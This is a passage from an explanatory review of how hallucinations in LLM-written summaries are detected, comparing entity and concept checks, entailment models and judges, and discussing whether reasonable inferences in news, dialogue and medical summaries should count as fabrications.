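| Extrinsic hallucination, false or impossible to confirm | 421 | 14.8% |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 55 | 1.9% |

One summary gave the location as "Cardiff", which was correct but did not appear in the article. Another gave a café the invented name "Waverley". A third placed a power station in Swansea, which the article mentioned only as a man's home town.

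Simply flagging every entity that doesn't appear in the article identified hallucinations with 92.93% accuracy. The team's classifier, which also searches the article for each entity, reached 93.09%. Roughly 31% of the entities were hallucinated and the simple search was wrong about 7% of the time, so even if every error was a false alarm, about four in five of the entities it flagged were hallucinated.

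That is far better than the 29% for exact matching on news from CNN and the Daily Mail. The matching rules may have differed, but the main reason is probably that the two sets of summaries contain hallucinations at different rates. When Akani and colleagues ran BART with its ordinary settings on both datasets, an average of 0.5% of the entities in a CNN and Daily Mail summary had no counterpart in the article, compared with 27.7% for XSum. A check that works well on one model's summaries can therefore produce mostly false alarms on another's.

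However, 441 of the 862 extrinsic hallucinations (51%) were true, so an entity can be hallucinated without being false. The word search's accuracy fell to 81.25% when it had to pick out the false entities. A program that never flagged anything would have scored about 85%, because about 85% of the entities were true.

To separate true additions from false ones, Cao and colleagues blank out the entity in the summary and calculate how likely a language model is to fill the gap with it. They do this twice, using one model that has only the rest of the summary and another that also has the article:

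prior probability = P(entity | rest of summary)

posterior probability = P(entity | rest of summary, source)

If an entity has several tokens, the program multiplies their probabilities. Suppose the gap comes before "has set out his proposals for dealing with the migrant crisis". Without the article, a model might give "Jean-Claude Juncker" a probability of 0.1. An article that quotes a Mr Juncker addressing the European Parliament might raise that probability to 0.8. For the café name "Waverley", both probabilities would stay near zero, because neither the sentence nor the article contains evidence for that name.

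A classifier then compares each entity with labelled examples on three features: the prior, the posterior, and whether the entity occurs in the article. It finds the 20 most similar examples and gives the entity their most common label. This raised accuracy on true and false entities from 81.25% to 90.95%. The posterior contributed most, since removing it lowered the macro F1 from 81.8 to 70.3, while removing the prior lowered it only to 80.1.

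The classifier is still not reliable enough to dismiss flags by itself. In a harder test with three labels (supported, true addition and false addition), it recognised only 56% of the false additions, and 39% of the entities it labelled as true additions were something else. The team had also removed the 55 intrinsic hallucinations from the data, which a word search normally misses because their words occur in the article. If the classifier had missed all 55, its accuracy at finding hallucinations would have been about 91% instead of 92.93%.

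A more basic problem with using probability as a guide to truth is that a high probability partly reflects how familiar a name is. Cao and colleagues traced many of the true additions to the model's training articles. Juncker stopped being Commission President in 2019, but a model trained on older news could still assign that title a high probability in a summary of a later article, where it would be false.

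### What speakers leave unsaid

LLMs add plausible interpretations as well as facts about the world. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) studied summaries of everyday conversations. About 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B were circumstantial inferences, which are conclusions that the conversation makes plausible but does not state. For BART, the share was 1%. Both LLMs date from 2023, so the share may differ for newer models.

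In one of the conversations, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late, and they discuss who can pick Johnny up from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", although neither of them does. Ferracane and colleagues explain such gaps with the philosopher H. P. Grice's maxim of quantity, which says that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Parents have no reason to tell each other that a child is theirs, but the summary states the relationship because an outside reader needs to know it.

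Whether a concept check flags "their son" depends on the extractor. A check limited to names matches Greg, Betsy and Johnny to the source and raises no flag, while one that includes noun phrases flags the phrase. Only the broader extractor finds the invented state grant in the Leeds summary, so catching more hallucinations also means raising more disputed flags.

Circumstantial inferences also vary in strength. In another conversation, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary describes Peyton as "their daughter". Ferracane and colleagues consider this plausible, but people also call their partners "honey". An editor would want "daughter" flagged, even if flagging "son" in the other summary seems pedantic.

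An entailment model can accept a flagged claim that has no matching phrase in the source, but Havaldar and colleagues found that ordinary entailment models are poorly suited to this. They distinguish explicit entailment, which follows from the words and grammar of a text, from implied entailment, which also takes a step such as logical reasoning or world knowledge. In one of their examples, a cashier asks Alex whether he has brought a bag, and he grumbles that he forgot and needs to buy one. The text explicitly entails that Alex needs to buy a bag, but only implies that the shop does not give bags away.

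The team trained the same model on each of four standard datasets. Three of the models recognised at least 90% of the explicit entailments but only 50% to 53% of the implied ones. The fourth, trained on deliberately difficult examples, recognised 98% of the explicit entailments and 71% of the implied ones. The models probably miss implied entailments because only 4% to 16% of the entailments in the four datasets are implied. An LLM wrote the test items, mostly from material about conversation and social norms, so the models might do better on reports and contracts. Still, an entailment model that has not learned from implied content may raise the same false alarms as the concept check.

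People also disagree about some cases. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* by Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), linguists examined 770 sentences from meeting summaries and found that 131 (17%) were faithful on one reasonable reading and unfaithful on another. They attributed 29% of these to implicit reasoning. The paper gives examples from news summaries. In one, a boy's parents "jumped in" to pull him from a pit, but the article states only that they rescued him. In another, a "fishing boat" is taking on water, but the article describes a converted trawler, which may no longer be used for fishing. A more accurate matcher would not settle these cases, because readers disagree about what the summary's words imply.

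### How much recent models leave in doubt

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, by Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), provides the best recent measurement of this uncertain content. They labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by several LLMs, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and searched the web when the document alone was not enough.

| Label | Meaning | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | The document implies the sentence and contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in it | 61% |
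| Implicitly supported | The document implies the sentence, but some part has no equivalent | 13% |
| Out-Dependent | The sentence follows only if the reader adds knowledge of the world | 9% |
| Fabricated | The sentence does not follow even with that knowledge, and the document does not contradict it | 12% |
| Contradicting | The document implies that the sentence is false | About 3% |

Most of the remaining sentences state no facts. Fewer than 1% are ambiguous, with readings that belong under different labels.

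These shares suggest that a check would raise many false alarms even if it recognised every paraphrase. If it flagged every sentence without explicit support, it would flag about 37% of the sentences: the 13% that are implicitly supported, the 9% that are Out-Dependent and the 15% that are fabricated or contradicting. Ding and colleagues class only the last group as unfaithful, so by their definition roughly 41% of the flags would be correct. If Out-Dependent sentences also count as hallucinations, the figure rises to about 65%.

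A golf article shows why the choice is difficult. It reports that Jack Nicklaus received a green jacket in 1963 and had six of them by 1986. The summary credits him with winning the Masters Tournament six times. The winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, so a golf fan may see an ordinary paraphrase, while someone who does not follow golf has to look it up. Ding and colleagues class the sentence as Out-Dependent. By their definition, replacing "New York" with "USA" would also be Out-Dependent because it relies on a fact of geography, but Akani and colleagues accept it as an inference.

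The overall shares are unrepresentative because the documents come from *FaithBench* by Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), which selected passages whose summaries automatic detectors had disagreed about. Comparisons between models are more informative. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, while 16% were Out-Dependent or ambiguous. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, 32% were unfaithful. As models invent less, a growing share of the flagged content will probably be merely disputed.

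LLM judges tend to make the opposite mistake. Those Ding and colleagues tested mostly classed Out-Dependent sentences as faithful, possibly because they failed to distinguish their own knowledge from the document's content. Using such a judge to review the concepts that a concept check flags would remove false alarms, but it would also approve most of the outside knowledge in the summary without marking it.

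### Strict and lenient judging of medical notes

The definition of fabrication is hardest to apply to medical notes, because a doctor's note is supposed to interpret what the patient said. *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a paper from the medical documentation software company Augnito, compares two ways of prompting an LLM to judge notes generated from 100 doctor-patient conversations. It sorts claims into five tiers, the second of which includes two kinds of rewording.

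| Tier | Conversation | Note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported |
| 2a. Paraphrase | Pain after every meal | Postprandial pain | Supported |
| 2b. Brand and generic names | Glucophage | Metformin | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning pain in the upper abdomen, and use of antacids | Likely peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
| 4. Speculated overreach | No family history | Family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
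| 5. Contradiction | Patient denies drinking alcohol | An alcohol-related problem | Hallucinated |

The example for tier 4 would fit better in tier 5, since the patient has denied any family history, but the intended boundary between tiers 3 and 4 is clear enough. Claims in tier 4, unlike those in tier 3, have no supporting evidence.

The strict judge had to reject any claim that the conversation did not state directly, and it flagged an average of 35.2% of the claims. The lenient judge could accept paraphrases and any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw. It flagged 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators rejected. Even if the strict judge flagged every claim that the annotators rejected, only about 30% of its flags can have been correct.

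Augnito changed several things at once, so the results do not show that accepting inferences caused the improvement. The lenient judge also received entries from medical reference works, a rule that brand and generic drug names are equivalent, and a five-step procedure in which "hallucinated" was the last resort. It also compared each claim with facts from every section of the note. The strict judge had flagged a plan to avoid penicillin because the patient's allergy was recorded in a different section, an error caused by the set-up rather than strictness.

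Similar averages also don't show that the lenient judge and the annotators rejected the same claims. If the annotators reject ten claims out of 100 and the judge rejects nine, they may have nine rejected claims in common or none. The paper reports only the averages, so readers can't tell how many dangerous claims the lenient judge accepted.

The sample note in *Beyond Literal Summarization* gives some reason for concern because it adds a quantity where it appears only to translate the patient's words into medical language. In the conversation, the patient reports having smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records a "15 pack-year history". One pack-year is a pack a day for a year, so the note assumes that the patient smoked one pack a day, which nobody mentions. The paper's table of verdicts doesn't cover this claim.

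Two of the lenient judge's verdicts are questionable. It accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard description of a patient with normal vital signs, but the conversation contains no vital signs. It also accepted advice to consider referral to a specialist if the symptoms persist, because guidelines recommend it. The advice may be sound, but the note records it as part of the doctor's plan, and the doctor never suggests a referral.

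### Background that writers add on purpose

People also add material to summaries, especially when writing for non-specialists. Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, compared summaries of medical research, mainly on cancer. They split each summary into facts, had five LLMs check every fact against the source paper's title and abstract, and counted a fact as a hallucination if at least three rejected it. By this measure, 40.6% of the facts in lay summaries written by people were hallucinations, compared with 9.6% in scientific summaries written by LLMs.

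This does not mean that people hallucinate four times as much as LLMs, because the human summaries were for lay readers, the LLM summaries were for scientists, and the two sets covered different papers. The lay writers could also draw on the full paper, but the judges had only the title and abstract, so a correct detail from the results section would count against the summary. Human experts who checked some of the facts agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Stenzl and colleagues think the gap probably reflects context added to help lay readers, and they call for a way to separate acceptable additions from unacceptable ones.

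Annotations of lay summaries support that explanation. For *PlainQAFact* by You and Guo (2025), annotators with biomedical training labelled 2,740 sentences from 200 summaries of medical reviews. They classed 44% as explanations that add something to the abstract, such as a definition or background. Two thirds of these explanations (796 sentences, or 29% of the total) had no supporting sentence in the abstract. You and Guo assume that these sentences are accurate because the same people wrote the summaries and the abstracts, but a check against the abstract alone would flag many of them.

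They solve this by checking explanations against a second source. A classifier first separates the sentences that simplify the abstract from those that add to it. The program then checks the simplifications against the abstract alone, and the explanations against both the abstract and passages retrieved from medical textbooks and a clinical reference work. If a summary explains that a bronchodilator opens the airways, the program can confirm this from a textbook even if the abstract never uses the word.

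Checking a second source works for general knowledge but not for claims about the study itself. Of the 1,213 explanatory sentences, 512 (42%) describe methods or results. A textbook may confirm that a drug usually lowers blood pressure, but not that it did so in this trial. A second source should therefore clear a flag only if the sentence is about the world in general. For other sentences, replacing the abstract with the full paper would probably remove many of these false alarms.

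### Should a reasonable inference count as a hallucination?

Maynez and colleagues' definition of faithfulness includes inference, but researchers who write rules for medical summaries have not agreed on whether to allow it. *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for summarizing clinical documents, uses instructions for finding hallucinations that treat any statement requiring inference, clinical reasoning or medical knowledge as unsupported, even if a doctor would consider it obvious.

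One reason to be strict is that a doctor who reads "diabetes" in a summary will assume somebody diagnosed it. Ferracane and colleagues defend circumstantial inferences in casual conversation but make an exception for this situation. Guessing that two speakers are Johnny's parents does little harm, whereas inferring diabetes from a discussion of blood sugar could affect treatment.

Strict rules are also easier to apply consistently. The annotators for *FaithBench* could label a hallucination "benign" if common sense, reasoning or world knowledge supported it, or label content "questionable" if people might disagree about it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.748 on clearly consistent and clearly unwanted content. It fell to 0.58 when they also had to separate questionable content, even though benign content counted as consistent. Much of the difficulty comes from differences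 in what people know. The team had to discard some sports articles because its annotators did not know the terminology.

*Beyond Literal Summarization*, by contrast, argues that models trained to lower the strict score may stop drawing the connections that make a medical note useful. A note that lists burning pain, daily ibuprofen and a father with ulcers but never mentions a possible ulcer would pass a strict test, but the next doctor would have to work out the diagnosis again. An editor who finds that seven in ten flags are false alarms will also soon stop reading them carefully, and may overlook the three that matter.

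The choice also changes which model has the lowest hallucination rate. This table gives the rates that Bao and colleagues found for three older models, first with only unwanted hallucinations counted and then with questionable and benign ones included. The summaries are all difficult cases, so the rates are much higher than in normal use.

| Model | Unwanted only | All three kinds | Rank among ten models |
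|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% | 62% | Rises from 2nd to 1st |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52% | 66% | Rises from 5th to joint 2nd |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 84% | Falls from 4th to joint 7th |

Claude added much more benign material than the other two. This makes it a worse summariser only for readers who don't want the additions.

*RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read Indian prescriptions, requires the model to infer each medicine's active ingredient because the prescription does not state it. As a compromise, the benchmark counts the answer as a fabrication only if the ingredient is wrong. It also counts fabrications separately by severity, so an invented laboratory test does not carry the same weight as an invented detail about the prescriber. This is fair to the model, but it depends on an answer key of correct inferences, which someone checking an ordinary summary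 does not have.

The strict side is right to define a flag by what is in the source, but a flag should not automatically count as an error, as the lenient side argues. A concept check can establish only that it found no counterpart in the source, so "not found in the source" is a more accurate label than "hallucination". Reviewers can then apply the rule that suits the document. They might accept "their son" in a summary of a chat but require evidence for every diagnosis in a summary of a patient's record.

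The summariser can make the reviewer's work easier by marking its inferences. If it writes "possible peptic ulcer, given daily ibuprofen use and pain after meals" when the doctor never named that diagnosis, the check will still flag it. But the reviewer can see that the diagnosis is an inference and look up the facts behind it in the conversation.

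## Which fabrications pass the check?

A false claim passes a concept check if every concept extracted from it has a match in the source, or if the check extracts nothing from it. The table shows the main ways this happens. The examples about the dog, the drug, the eye test and the boxer come from real summaries, and the others are illustrations.

| Cause of the miss | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
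| False relation | A new law lets dogs eat at restaurants | New rules let you eat your dog |
| Changed verb | A drug is ready to be given | The drug was given |
| Reversed result | An eye test was negative | The eye test was positive |
| Wrong speaker | Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late | Betsy has to work late |
| Invented motive | Osei told the council about the closure | Osei, hoping to embarrass the council, told it about the closure |
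| Overlooked concept | A patient's illness has no name | The patient has leukaemia, a word the extractor fails to mark |
| Loose match | "Adams" | "Double Olympic champion Nicola Adams" |

### Known concepts in false claims

In the dog example, which Fischer and colleagues took from a set of BBC news summaries, the source and the summary both mention new rules, dogs and eating. Only the roles differ, because the dog eats in one text and is eaten in the other. Comparing triples can reveal this kind of error, as it did when Goodrich and colleagues swapped the dates and places in Barack Obama's biography.

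*InFi-Check* (2026) lists five kinds of intrinsic error: wrong predicates, entities, circumstances (such as times or places), references and logical links. A summariser can make all five using only material from the source. For instance, merging two sentences can leave a pronoun referring to the wrong person.

A changed verb can turn a plan into an event. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, raters examined summaries of phone calls about heart attack patients. Several times, the referring doctor had said that a drug was being considered or was ready, and the summary reported it as given. The drug's name matches, so a check on noun phrases misses the error, but a receiving hospital might withhold a dose that the patient still needs. Two of the 31 summaries also listed events in the wrong order, an error that leaves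 every concept and possibly every triple intact.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* gives similar examples from GPT-4. One summary reported a positive result for HINTS, an eye-movement examination for patients with vertigo, when the result was negative. Another presented an interim plan, to follow up laboratory tests and psychiatric advice, as the final plan, when the final plan was that the patient could safely go home. A check could catch the first error by treating "positive HINTS exam" as a single concept and requiring an exact match, but that rule would also flag many faithful paraphrases. It would not catch the second error, because the interim plan does appear in the notes.

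A summary of a conversation can pass the check even when it swaps the speakers, because both names appear in the transcript and match wherever the summary puts them. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a framework for classifying errors in dialogue summaries, has a separate category for this error. One remedy is to store the speaker's name with every concept extracted from the transcript. For example, "working late" would be stored with Greg's name, so the check could flag a summary that attributes it to Betsy.

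### Claims with nothing to extract

Some fabrications can pass the check because they add no new names, numbers or technical terms. If a summary states that Osei was "hoping to embarrass the council", a noun-phrase extractor finds only Osei and the council, both of which are in the source. *DIAL-SUMMER* counts an invented reason for a speaker's words as a hallucination, along with definitions and corrections from outside the conversation. An added definition usually brings new nouns, but a motive may need only a verb or an adverb. In "Osei reluctantly told the council", the word "reluctantly" adds a claim about Osei's state of mind.

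In other cases the summary contains a new concept, but the extractor misses it. Fischer and colleagues found that their named-entity recogniser failed to mark "leukaemia". A missed concept goes untested, just as a names-only check never tests the state grant in the Leeds summary. A broader extractor would solve this problem, but it would not catch the invented motive.

Loose matching lets through some fabrications that the extractor finds. In one of the methods that Fischer and colleagues tested, "Double Olympic champion Nicola Adams" scored as very similar to "Adams". If the source doesn't mention the medals, the summary has added a fact, and the check misses it because the similarity is high. A safer rule would check the title and the first name separately, since each adds information.

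### Falsehoods already in the source

A concept check passes a falsehood that the source contains. Suppose the clinic in Leeds treated 412 patients but its press release gives the number as 421. A summary that repeats 421 is faithful to the press release, so the check is correct to pass it. Finding the error requires a second source, such as the clinic's records.

The check can miss a fabrication when one generated text becomes the source for another. The medical note that recorded a "15 pack-year history" had added an assumption about how much the patient smoked each day. If an LLM later summarizes that note for a specialist and repeats the phrase, the phrase will match the note. Comparing the second summary with the original conversation would still reveal the addition, so the check should use the earliest document available.

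### An entity check and six other methods

Fischer and colleagues compared their entity check with six other automatic methods by correlating each method's scores with human ratings of summaries. They used the 2,000 XSum summaries and 373 sentence pairs on which they had tested similarity functions, and added 1,600 summaries from SummEval.

| Method | What it compares | Correlation, XSum | Correlation, SummEval | Faithful sentence scored higher |
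|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Embeddings of single tokens | 0.501 | 0.17 | 77.5% |
| Semantic role labelling | Phrases with the same role, such as agent | 0.393 | 0.13 | 69.4% |
| Sentence similarity | Each summary sentence and the closest source sentence | 0.392 | 0.24 | 69.7% |
| Entailment | Whether the source implies each summary sentence | 0.366 | 0.22 | 88.5% |
| Entity check | Named entities of the same type | 0.252 | 0.12 | 29.5% |
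| Question answering | Answers that the two texts give to the same questions | 0.228 | 0.13 | 71.9% |
| Open information extraction | Triples with free-form relations | 0.169 | 0.10 | 49.0% |

The entity check's correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.252 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the human ratings, and 0.12 for about 1%. Adding the entity check to BERTScore raised the rank correlation only from 0.485 to 0.493, while adding entailment raised it to 0.535.

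The XSum ratings may overstate how well the entity check works. Annotators marked the unfaithful words in each summary, and the rating is roughly the share of words left unmarked. Fischer and colleagues point out that "I hate you", as a summary of "I love you", would score 66% because only one word in three is wrong. On SummEval's scale from 1 to 5, the same sentence would probably get a 1 or a 2. A method that ignores verbs therefore loses little on XSum when a wrong verb reverses the meaning. The ratings may also understate how well the entailment model works. It gave a score of 0% to "Moscow imposed sanctions on Turkey" because the source reports that Russia suspended them, but the human rating for such a summary is usually high.

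The check scored 29.5% in the sentence test, much worse than guessing, but many of its errors were probably ties rather than preferences for the false sentence. Ties counted as errors, and they were likely because both sentences usually named only entities from the source. If 70% of the pairs had been ties and the check had decided all the others correctly, it would still have scored only 30%.

But for someone using the check to find hallucinations, a tie at a perfect score is a miss, because the check doesn't flag the false sentence. The 29.5% is also the best result of several versions, and came from one that compared embeddings. The version that scored 0.252 on XSum counted shared words, and it reached only 18.5% on the sentence pairs.

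### Why the scores were wrong

Fischer and colleagues then examined 100 XSum summaries for each method, 50 that it had scored too high and 50 that it had scored too low. For the entity check, they found these causes:

| Cause | Scored too high | Scored too low |
|---|---|---|
| The summary had no entities, so the score defaulted to 100% | 50% | – |
| The recogniser overlooked important entities in the summary or source | 26% | 61% |
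| The source had no entity of the same type, so the check skipped the summary's entity | 16% | – |
| The entities matched correctly, but the summary's faithfulness did not depend on them | 14% | 30% |
| Two mentions of the same entity, such as "Myles Anderson" and "Anderson", scored as different | – | 24% |
| The program split text wrongly, as in "1.5million" | – | 12% |
| The recogniser gave an entity the wrong type, as when it labelled "World" a person | – | 12% |

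The first column adds up to more than 100% because some summaries had several problems. The check found and matched the entities correctly in only 14% of the summaries with inflated scores. Most of the others passed because the check tested too little. In the sentence test, by contrast, the entities nearly always matched. The XSum models produced more fabricated content, so a better extractor would have caught more of their errors.

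Much of the trouble with extraction arose because the generated summaries were entirely in lower case, and recognisers rely on capitals to find names. Fischer and colleagues suggest restoring the capitals before extraction. Current LLMs capitalise names correctly, so the 50% and 61% figures are probably too high for their summaries. However, a sentence without names will still pass, and in a longer summary the names in other sentences can hide that it was not checked.

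Open information extraction failed for other reasons. The triples left out important information in 44% of the summaries it scored too high and 52% of those it scored too low. The program extracted (a man, has been, found) from a report that a man had been found guilty of murdering a soldier, and (Children, in, UK) from "More than a third of children in the UK have been sexually abused". The second triple would match almost any article about British children, whatever the summary claimed had happened to them.

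In 40% of the summaries with inflated scores, common words such as "the" and "in" made unrelated triples look similar. Of the summaries that scored too low, 26% contained faithful information that no source triple covered, 20% were too heavily paraphrased, and 16% had no triples. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the method is unsuitable for assessing faithfulness in its current form. They recommend semantic role labelling instead because it records more detail, although it also makes errors, such as labelling the "United" in "Manchester United" as a verb.

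### Counting missed errors in basketball reports

Correlations do not show how many individual errors a check catches. To measure that, someone has to find the errors first. Thomson and Reiter (2020) did this for 21 computer-generated basketball reports in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*. The source for each report was a table of scores and player statistics, not a document. Three annotators who knew the sport marked every mistake, and a majority vote decided its type. They found 418 errors, about 20 per report.

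Thomson and Reiter used these annotations to test an existing metric that extracts facts from a report as tuples and compares them with the table. The metric can detect only wrong names and numbers.

| Type of error | Errors found by annotators | Share caught by the metric | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 34.3% | A half-time score of 59–42 that was really 46–52 |
| Name | 105 | 38.8% | The wrong arena |
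| Word | 80 | None | A "strong" first half for the team that was losing |
| Context | 19 | None | A player who "added" 15 points, apparently for the opposing team |
| Impossible or too slow to check | 6 | None | A player's scoring average partway through the season |
| Other | 3 | None | – |

The annotators did not agree on a type for the remaining 21 errors. The context error shows how a claim can mislead even when all its facts are correct. Isaiah Thomas did score 15 points, but he played for the Phoenix Suns and the previous sentence was about the Memphis Grizzlies.

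By these percentages, the metric caught about 104 of the 397 errors that had an agreed type, or 26%. A perfect check on names and numbers would have caught 289, or 73%. The metric missed about 185 errors of the kinds it was built to find, and another 108 that were outside its scope. As in the XSum summaries, poor extraction and matching caused more misses than the basic limits of the approach did.

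Many of the facts the metric missed appeared in the report in a different form from the table. The metric could handle "Solomon Hill scored 30 points" but not a "double-double", which means reaching double figures in two categories such as points and rebounds. The generators nearly always used this term incorrectly. The metric also missed a false claim about the first-half score, because the table listed points only by quarter. The arithmetic rule in *CHI* would help with that claim, since a program could add the first two quarters, but not with a player's total over two games, because the table covered only one.

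The flags were not very reliable either. Of the flags for numbers, 57.1% matched an error the annotators had found, as did 75.5% of the flags for names. Part of the mismatch may come from the definition of an error, since Thomson and Reiter asked whether a statement was true, even if the table did not contain it.

Earlier researchers used the same metric to give text generators scores above 90%. The metric misses nearly two thirds of wrong names and numbers, so it cannot support such scores. The percentages apply to generators from 2017 to 2020, which made far more mistakes than current LLMs. It is still useful to separate errors outside a check's scope from errors it should have caught, because the two require different remedies.

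### When an entity score does not separate good from bad

*Know Your Audience* (August, Lo et al., 2024) tested an entity score on plain-language summaries of ten scientific papers. GPT-3 wrote 120 short sections, and one of the researchers found hallucinations in 22 of them. The team scored each section by comparing its entities with those in the original text and calculating F1. The scores of the 22 sections did not differ significantly from those of the other 98 (p = 0.119). Scores from a question-answering method did not differ significantly either (p = 0.972).

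The paper describes 17 of the 22 cases by type. Nine contained incorrect additions, three contained correct additions, and five reversed a finding. In one reversal, the study found that time spent playing video games did not lead to aggression, but the summary said that it can. Both texts mention the same games and the same behaviour, so an entity score cannot detect the reversal. Some additions were also hard to match with a name or term. For example, one summary said that babies whose mothers ate nuts avoided "certain health problems", which the study had not examined.

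This is weak evidence that entity scores never help. With only 22 hallucinated sections, the test could easily have missed a modest difference, and the p-value would have been about 0.06 without the correction for running two tests. But a modest difference would be little use for checking individual summaries. Even if in the right direction, a difference of this size would mean a faithful section outscored a hallucinated one only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

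Scoring with F1 also put plain-language summaries at a disadvantage. F1 includes recall, so a section loses points for leaving out entities, which these summaries do on purpose. August and colleagues noticed that both automatic scores were higher when the wording was close to the original. Source precision would have been a fairer test of added content, although it would still have missed the five reversals.

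### How errors by recent LLMs divide

Whether a concept check is useful for current summaries depends largely on how often their hallucinations introduce new concepts. Four recent studies differ widely on this frequency.

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) classified 100 hallucinated statements from summaries of news articles, written by the better-performing models in the study, all from 2024 or earlier. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models whole novels and asked for summaries that answered specific questions.

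The other two studies are medical. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 12,999 sentences in medical consultation notes, nearly all written by GPT-4, and found that 191 were hallucinated. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, Nakano and Imura (2026) used the same categories for 11 summaries from a Japanese hospital and found 19 hallucinations.

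| Source material | New content | Other hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 17% | 83%, often wrong entities or predicates |
| Novels | 95% | 5%, divided between wrong relations and wrong entities |
| Medical consultations | 43% | 57%: reversed facts 30%, wrong context 17%, wrong causes 10% |
| Rehabilitation records | 32% | 68%: wrong context 63%, wrong causes 5% |

The figure for novels is probably much too high. The models read up to 114,000 tokens, but GPT-4o judged each summary against a single passage of about 4,000, so a correct detail from another chapter would count as new content. The results support this suspicion, since sentences that matched none of the passage's key facts were judged faithful only 27% to 46% of the time, compared with 55% to 58% for all sentences.

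The figure for news may be too low because Ravichander and colleagues discarded statements when it was unclear whether the article supported them, and many of those may have been inferences or background knowledge. The figure also depends on the quality of the model. A weaker model, OLMo 7B, produced 11 of the 17 additions, and in a further sample of 50 of its hallucinations, 46% were additions.

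Evidence suggests that newer models err mainly by adding unsupported claims. *Faithful by Design* (2026) rated summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The summaries scored worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55 across 51 summaries, while selective reporting averaged 2.71. In Ding and colleagues' work, which included GPT-5, fabricated sentences outnumbered contradictions by about four to one. In Google's AI answers, claims missing from every cited page outnumbered contradicted claims by more than two to one.

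Specialised documents can reverse this pattern. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examined summaries of reports on operations to remove blood clots from the brain. It found that 44.74% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side for a blood vessel and 30.70% misidentified the vessel that was reopened. Such reports repeat "left", "right" and vessel names many times, so a search of the whole report will often find the wrong term somewhere.

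These percentages are only a rough guide to how many hallucinations the check can catch. If a summary changes 412 patients to 472, the error is intrinsic, but the check flags it because 472 does not appear in the source. An invented motive is extrinsic, but the check misses it if it contains no extractable concept. Excluding the doubtful figure for novels, the share of hallucinations that reuse or distort source content ranges from about a fifth to more than four fifths across these studies, which is too wide to justify a single figure for recall.

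If a check flagged all 82 fabricated sentences that Asgari and colleagues counted in 450 medical notes but none of the other hallucinations, 109 hallucinations would remain, or about one for every four notes. Just over half of those would be reversed facts, which the team considers the most concerning type. Most of the reversed facts were in the treatment plan section, where a reader who was not at the consultation cannot tell whether the note is correct.

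## How do medical vocabularies change the check?

Doctors use many names for the same thing. A patient's records may contain "white blood cell count" in one note and "WBC" in the next, or a drug's brand name alongside its generic name. A check that compares strings raises false alarms for such pairs, but large medical vocabularies list these names and give each concept an identifier. SNOMED CT covers general clinical terms, RxNorm covers drugs, and LOINC covers laboratory tests and other measurements. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), maintained by the US National Library of Medicine, connects these vocabularies with many others.

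A concept check can replace each medical term with its identifier in a medical vocabulary, then compare the summary's identifiers with those of the source document. This is a form of knowledge-base linking, and it suits medicine because most of the diseases, drugs and tests in a summary have an entry in some vocabulary.

### Matching names and losing context

Suppose that a patient's notes contain this passage:

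> "Started Rocephin for pneumonia. No history of diabetes. Mother had breast cancer."

An LLM summarizes it as follows:

> "The patient, who has diabetes and a history of breast cancer, received ceftriaxone for pneumonia."

Rocephin is a brand name for the antibiotic ceftriaxone, so the summary has the right drug. Both of the other diagnoses are false.

| Concept in the summary | Exact strings | Identifiers | Identifiers with context |
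|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Match | Match | Match |
| Ceftriaxone | No match | Match | Match |
| Diabetes | Match | Match | No match, because the notes rule it out |
| Breast cancer | Match | Match | No match, because the mother had it |
| Source precision | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

With identifiers, the check no longer raises a false alarm about the drug, but it gives a perfect score to a summary with two false diagnoses. The identifier for diabetes represents the disease, whether or not this patient has it. To catch these errors, the check must also record whether each condition is present or absent and whose condition it is.

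The check may also need to record where a finding came from. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial products that draft notes from consultations. In notes of telephone consultations, two of the products rewrote the patient's own account as physical examination findings. The symptoms in such a note match those in the conversation, so their identifiers match as well.

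Matching brand names also takes a step that the example leaves out. RxNorm has separate, linked entries for a brand and its active ingredient, so the program has to follow the link before comparing them. The lenient judge in the Augnito study also needed an explicit rule to match brands with ingredients.

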